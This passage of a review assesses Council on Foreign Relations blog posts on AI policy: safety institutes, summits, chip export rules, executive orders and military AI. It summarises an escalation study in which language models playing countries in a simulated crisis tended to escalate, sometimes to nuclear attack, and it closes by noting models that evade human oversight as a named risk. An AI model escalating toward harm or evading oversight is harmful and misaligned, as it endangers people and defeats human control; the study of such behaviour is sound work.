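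The weekly reports did not focus on the institutes until November. On November 8, Duffy and Fendorf reported that the UK and Singapore had signed an agreement to share information, research and testing. They did not mention that the UK had announced the agreement at Bletchley and then taken months to work out the terms, as it had with the American partnership.

Two weeks later Duffy and Fendorf covered the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The members made the United States the first chair, though the chair's role seemed unclear, and announced $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Duffy and Fendorf counted eleven countries, but the founding members were nine countries and the EU. They also credited the whole network with testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, which only the American and British institutes had done. They did not mention the network's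 own first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1. They were better on the politics than on these details, writing that the coming change of president overshadowed the event even as the organizers stressed that their work was bipartisan.

The Council on Foreign Relations listing gives the headlines of the 40 items in the eight reports from October 4 to November 22. Three items were about the safety of the most advanced AI (the veto, the Singapore agreement and the San Francisco meeting), and three were about competition cases involving Google. Six dealt with election interference or disinformation, two with political advertising and two with spyware. These proportions are reasonable for the weeks around a presidential election.

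Only one of the three safety items, on the veto, mentioned existential risk, and only to identify the people who had signed a letter. The other two covered who was meeting, what they had agreed to share and how much they would spend. In its coverage of both summits and the San Francisco meeting, *Cyber Week in Review* did not explain what a dangerous model might do or why governments thought it urgent to test for those dangers. Disinformation needed no such explanation, because readers could already see examples.

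### After the reports ended

The weekly report ended before the new U.S. administration changed these institutions. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models, mainly for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and now also evaluates Chinese models. The UK had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Duffy and Fendorf were right to be uneasy in San Francisco, but the institutions survived with a narrower focus.

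The summits changed more, and safety, the central concern at Bletchley, became one topic among many. The leaders at Seoul had already made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety, which the blog's item missed. In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, which concentrated on investment, jobs and public benefit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and the UK both refused to sign the final statement, and the British government complained that it did too little on national security and practical governance. A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, with an emphasis on access and development. The United States was among the more than eighty governments and organizations that endorsed the non-binding declaration there. Companies and institutes continued the testing work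 that began at Bletchley.

In its final report in September 2024, the UN body that the blog had covered in one sentence recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American opposition. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue is a forum for governments. Neither can regulate anyone, but both are standing bodies open to every UN member, while each summit has depended on a willing host.

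The UK is now trying to make control of AI a central issue again. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan in effect revives Sunak's hope of mediating between Washington, Brussels and Beijing, and the G20 suits that aim better than Seoul did because China is a member. The proposal for independent checks also addresses the weakness that Duffy and Fendorf noticed in May 2024, when the companies promised to stop at a limit they had not yet set.

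## Explainers and commentary on United States policy

Five of the six Net Politics posts from 2025 are about AI in the United States. They and a December 2024 commentary on chips cover US attempts to keep AI technology from China, the change of president, and the government's own use of AI.

### The chip rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump took office, the Biden administration released a rule on exporting advanced AI technology, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, explained it the same day in *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025).

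The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners were mostly exempt. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect to get nothing. Everyone else fell in between, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were investing heavily in AI. Orders of up to 1,700 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, didn't count toward any national cap. Beyond that, a country in the middle group could import up to 50,000 chips. A foreign company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years for data centers in that country. Officials set that limit to let the buyer train a model about a year behind the best. American companies that met the standards had no chip limit but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home.

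Two other parts of the rule went beyond chip sales. One restricted cloud access, because Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could legally rent American chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The other required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Open models were exempt, and the threshold for closed models would rise as open ones improved, since restricting a closed model is pointless when anyone can download an equally good open one.

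Horowitz thought the rule's survival might depend on whether Trump's officials, such as AI adviser David Sacks, saw it as a way to hold China back or as a burden on American companies. An Oracle executive had already argued that the caps would hand markets to Huawei. Horowitz added that the new administration might keep the cloud controls even if it rejected the rest.

The Commerce Department dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had made "second-tier". Horowitz had covered the burden on companies at length but had not discussed how countries in the middle group might react.

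The rule remained law but went unenforced, because a press release can't repeal a regulation, and companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review only in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

The rule now in force took effect on November 19, 2026. It removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but requires a license for chips bound for data centers serving Chinese companies above a certain level, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is low, roughly the computing power of 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary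 Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass chips on, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

| Subject | January 2025 rule | Rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for close partners | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt |
| Chips for the middle group | Licenses and caps above small orders | Licenses for some groups of countries and the five named ones |
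| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Restricted | License needed above the threshold |
| Weights of the largest closed models | License needed | No specific control |

The explainer therefore passes its test. Horowitz identified the people who would decide and the argument that would sway them. He also identified the one part of the rule whose purpose the new administration would share, though the administration took 22 months to act on it.

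He did not consider that Trump's officials might loosen the controls on China itself. In April 2025 they stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits for China, and three months later they allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. They later permitted sales of the more powerful H200, which passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia ended the sales on November 17, as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

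The administration was also divided. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. Horowitz was right to focus on individual officials, but they never settled on one of his two views.

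### The January 23 executive order

President Trump repealed Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office and signed a short replacement on January 23, 2025. Its stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Horowitz explained the new order the next day in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. He thought the repeal changed little, because agencies had already finished nearly all the tasks Biden had set them. The new order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sixty days to rewrite its memos on how agencies buy and use AI, and Horowitz thought those revisions would be the real test of how much policy would change.

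Horowitz wrote that the administration could keep the Biden policies that supported American leadership and cut the burdensome parts, repeal all of them and start again, or repeal all of them and leave each agency to act on its own.

What happened to the memos was closest to the first path. OMB kept extra safeguards for risky uses of AI but replaced Biden's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories with a single "high-impact" category. The Federation of American Scientists examined how this change affects accountability. Horowitz was right to stress these documents, because the country still has no general AI law. As the Atlantic Council noted in 2026, federal oversight depends on agency guidance, procurement policies, sector-specific rules and voluntary standards.

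But Horowitz left out the order's most important instruction, which was to write an AI Action Plan within six months. The law firm DLA Piper mentioned the plan in the opening lines of its summary, *White House AI Executive Order sets its sights on free-market innovation* (2025). Horowitz instead described a 180-day review of Biden-era actions. In the order, the 180 days were the deadline for the plan, and the review was to start immediately.

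The plan appeared in July 2025 and contained more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy and security, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. Its effects also went beyond the federal agencies that Horowitz was writing about. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed another order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to what states do. The law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) describes the order as putting the plan into operation. Horowitz's explainer was a poor guide to the administration's wider policy, though it covered agencies' use of AI well.

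### Chips and China's lag

Tobias Feakin, Australia's former ambassador for cyber affairs, published *Silicon Showdown* on December 4, 2024, two days after the United States put new restrictions on 140 Chinese companies and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. He argued that three years of such controls had slowed China and pushed chipmaking toward other countries, results he called remarkable.

Much of Feakin's evidence was about money and plans. Companies had announced plants in Arizona, Texas and Japan, India had committed $15 billion to three more, and projections put the United States' share of advanced chip manufacturing at 28 percent by 2032. These show where governments and companies wanted chips to be made, but few of the plants had affected supply by 2024. Feakin also reported that China had invested over $150 billion since 2014 but could make only 16 percent of the chips it needed,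 against a goal of 70 percent by 2025. He gave no year for the 16 percent figure. It also counts chips of every kind, so it is a weak measure of China's ability to make the advanced chips that the controls targeted.

Feakin forecast that China would probably stay five to ten years behind in cutting-edge chip manufacturing. That can't be tested yet, because only two years have passed and he did not say how long the gap would last. He also warned that the controls could speed up Chinese innovation, and he has been partly right. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that homemade chips had already cornered the Chinese market when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August 2026. American controls were only part of the cause, since Beijing was licensing imports case by case and the two companies had to keep outside the mainland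 most of the chips they were allowed to buy. Chinese chipmakers can also dominate a sheltered market with products well behind Nvidia's, so their sales don't show that the technical gap has closed.

The bigger problem is Feakin's assumption that a lead in chips would let the United States outpace China in AI. Even if China is five years behind in making chips, its best AI models are only months behind. Chinese developers could rent foreign chips, a gap the November 2026 rule is meant to close, and make better use of the chips they had.

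He expected China to retaliate against America's partners in the Indo-Pacific, much as it had restricted trade with Australia in 2020. The quickest response was instead against an American company, Nvidia. Nine days after the post, *Cyber Week in Review* reported that China would investigate it.

### AI in federal agencies

In *AI in the Federal Government*, published on August 5, 2025, Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at CFR and the University of Virginia, and Maximilian Hippold examined the government's own use of AI. Officials had listed more than 2,100 "use cases" by the end of 2024. Elbaum and Hippold thought the figure was inflated because agencies often counted systems rather than uses. The Energy Department, for example, had entered one AI-assisted word processor three times. Their criticism is a useful correction to the blog's last weekly report, which had repeated an earlier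 count from the same inventory without question.

Elbaum and Hippold then used the Justice Department as a case study. They counted 240 AI systems serving about 100 to 110 distinct uses. Fewer than 5 percent of the systems were department-wide, and almost 70 percent belonged to a single bureau. The department had twelve license plate readers and nine tools for transcribing audio and video. An FBI analyst on one criminal case might need seven systems and have to move data between them by hand. Elbaum and Hippold recommended buying AI faster, making it easier for bureaus to see what others already had, and using AI that supports a whole workflow instead of a single task.

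This is the best documented of the blog's late posts, but one department can't represent the whole government. Later work supports its account of slow purchasing. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) still blamed dysfunctional procurement, along with pay caps and slow hiring. Federal use of AI has grown anyway. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counts 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026, up from 472 in 2022, but only 28 of 441 agencies had any. A second Brookings study, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), found that a handful of large agencies account for most use. The Justice Department had many overlapping systems, but the more basic problem across the government is that most agencies have bought little or no AI.

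Elbaum and Hippold treated separation between bureaus almost entirely as waste. Their examples include facial recognition, license plate tracking and software that predicts inmates' security levels. Connecting such systems makes it easier to follow people and harder to contain a mistake. The two did not discuss privacy or wrongful decisions, although OMB's memos under both presidents required extra safeguards for uses like these.

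### The Pentagon between hype and alarm

Elbaum returned to the subject with Jonathan Panter, also of CFR, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, published on December 2, 2025. They argued that a military can expect too much of AI and become overconfident, or expect too little and fall behind its rivals. As an example of hype, they described unnamed companies that market language models as able to replace intelligence analysts immediately, even though the models make false statements and the Pentagon is short of clean data.

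Elbaum and Panter base their case against alarmism on their own experiment, reported in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They reran the peaceful starting scenario from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) with one small model, Mistral 7B, and scored how aggressive its choices were. In the original study, language models played eight countries in a 14-day crisis, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and all five models tended to escalate.

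Turning the model's randomness down almost to zero lowered the average score from 6.37 to 3.33, and telling the model to write out its thoughts on de-escalation before acting lowered it to 2.76. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. Nuclear actions disappeared under the de-escalation prompt, but they were already rare, with about six across ten full games.

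These results show that a model's setup affects its behavior, so the alarming findings are not a fixed property of language models. They don't show that a model would give good advice in a crisis. Elbaum and Panter acknowledged in the paper that they had tested only one model and had not measured whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. A model that always backs down could therefore score very well. Escalation also continued under every setting, though more slowly. In the blog post, they mentioned none of these limits and suggested that purpose-built models would do much better still, which they had not tested. The omission was odd because they were warning against unsupported claims about AI.

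Elbaum and Panter sensibly advised the Pentagon to build its own team to check vendors' claims, introduce systems in stages while evaluating them, and train senior officials. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 put speed first. According to War on the Rocks, it required the military to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. War on the Rocks credited the strategy with much of the department's recent progress, but Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* took the opposite view. A 30-day deadline leaves little time for the staged evaluation that Elbaum and Panter recommended.

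Elbaum and Panter had also described military adoption of AI as "still in its infancy". By April 2026 the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, and AI tools had helped to rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The two risks in the post, expecting too much of AI and expecting too little, also leave out the main Pentagon dispute of 2026, which was over who sets the limits on models that both sides agreed were useful. Anthropic, one of the partners that Elbaum and Panter had listed, refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued, as The Cipher Brief recounts in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

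### Where safety fits

These posts mostly treat AI as an advantage that the United States must secure, but they differ over how. Feakin wanted to extend the lead over China through controls and alliances, while Elbaum and his co-authors wanted better use of AI at home. Varun Sivaram's February 2025 post on electricity also treats AI this way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations summary, it presented a Duke University study arguing that the existing power system could supply the data centers that AI development needs.

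Safety gets the most space in Horowitz's explainer on the executive order. He pointed out that the order did not mention the US AI Safety Institute and argued for strengthening it, partly because it checked whether new models could help adversaries design biological weapons. The administration kept the institute's testing work but narrowed its focus. Horowitz, too, saw the institute as a means to American leadership. He later co-wrote *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, which warned that a reorganization would hold the military back.

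Elsewhere in the posts, safety mostly means reliability or protection from theft. The control on model weights, for instance, was meant to keep China from obtaining American models, and would not have addressed a dangerous model that stayed in the United States. Neither Horowitz nor Elbaum and Panter discussed models that evade human oversight, which ministers at Seoul had already named as a severe risk in May 2024.
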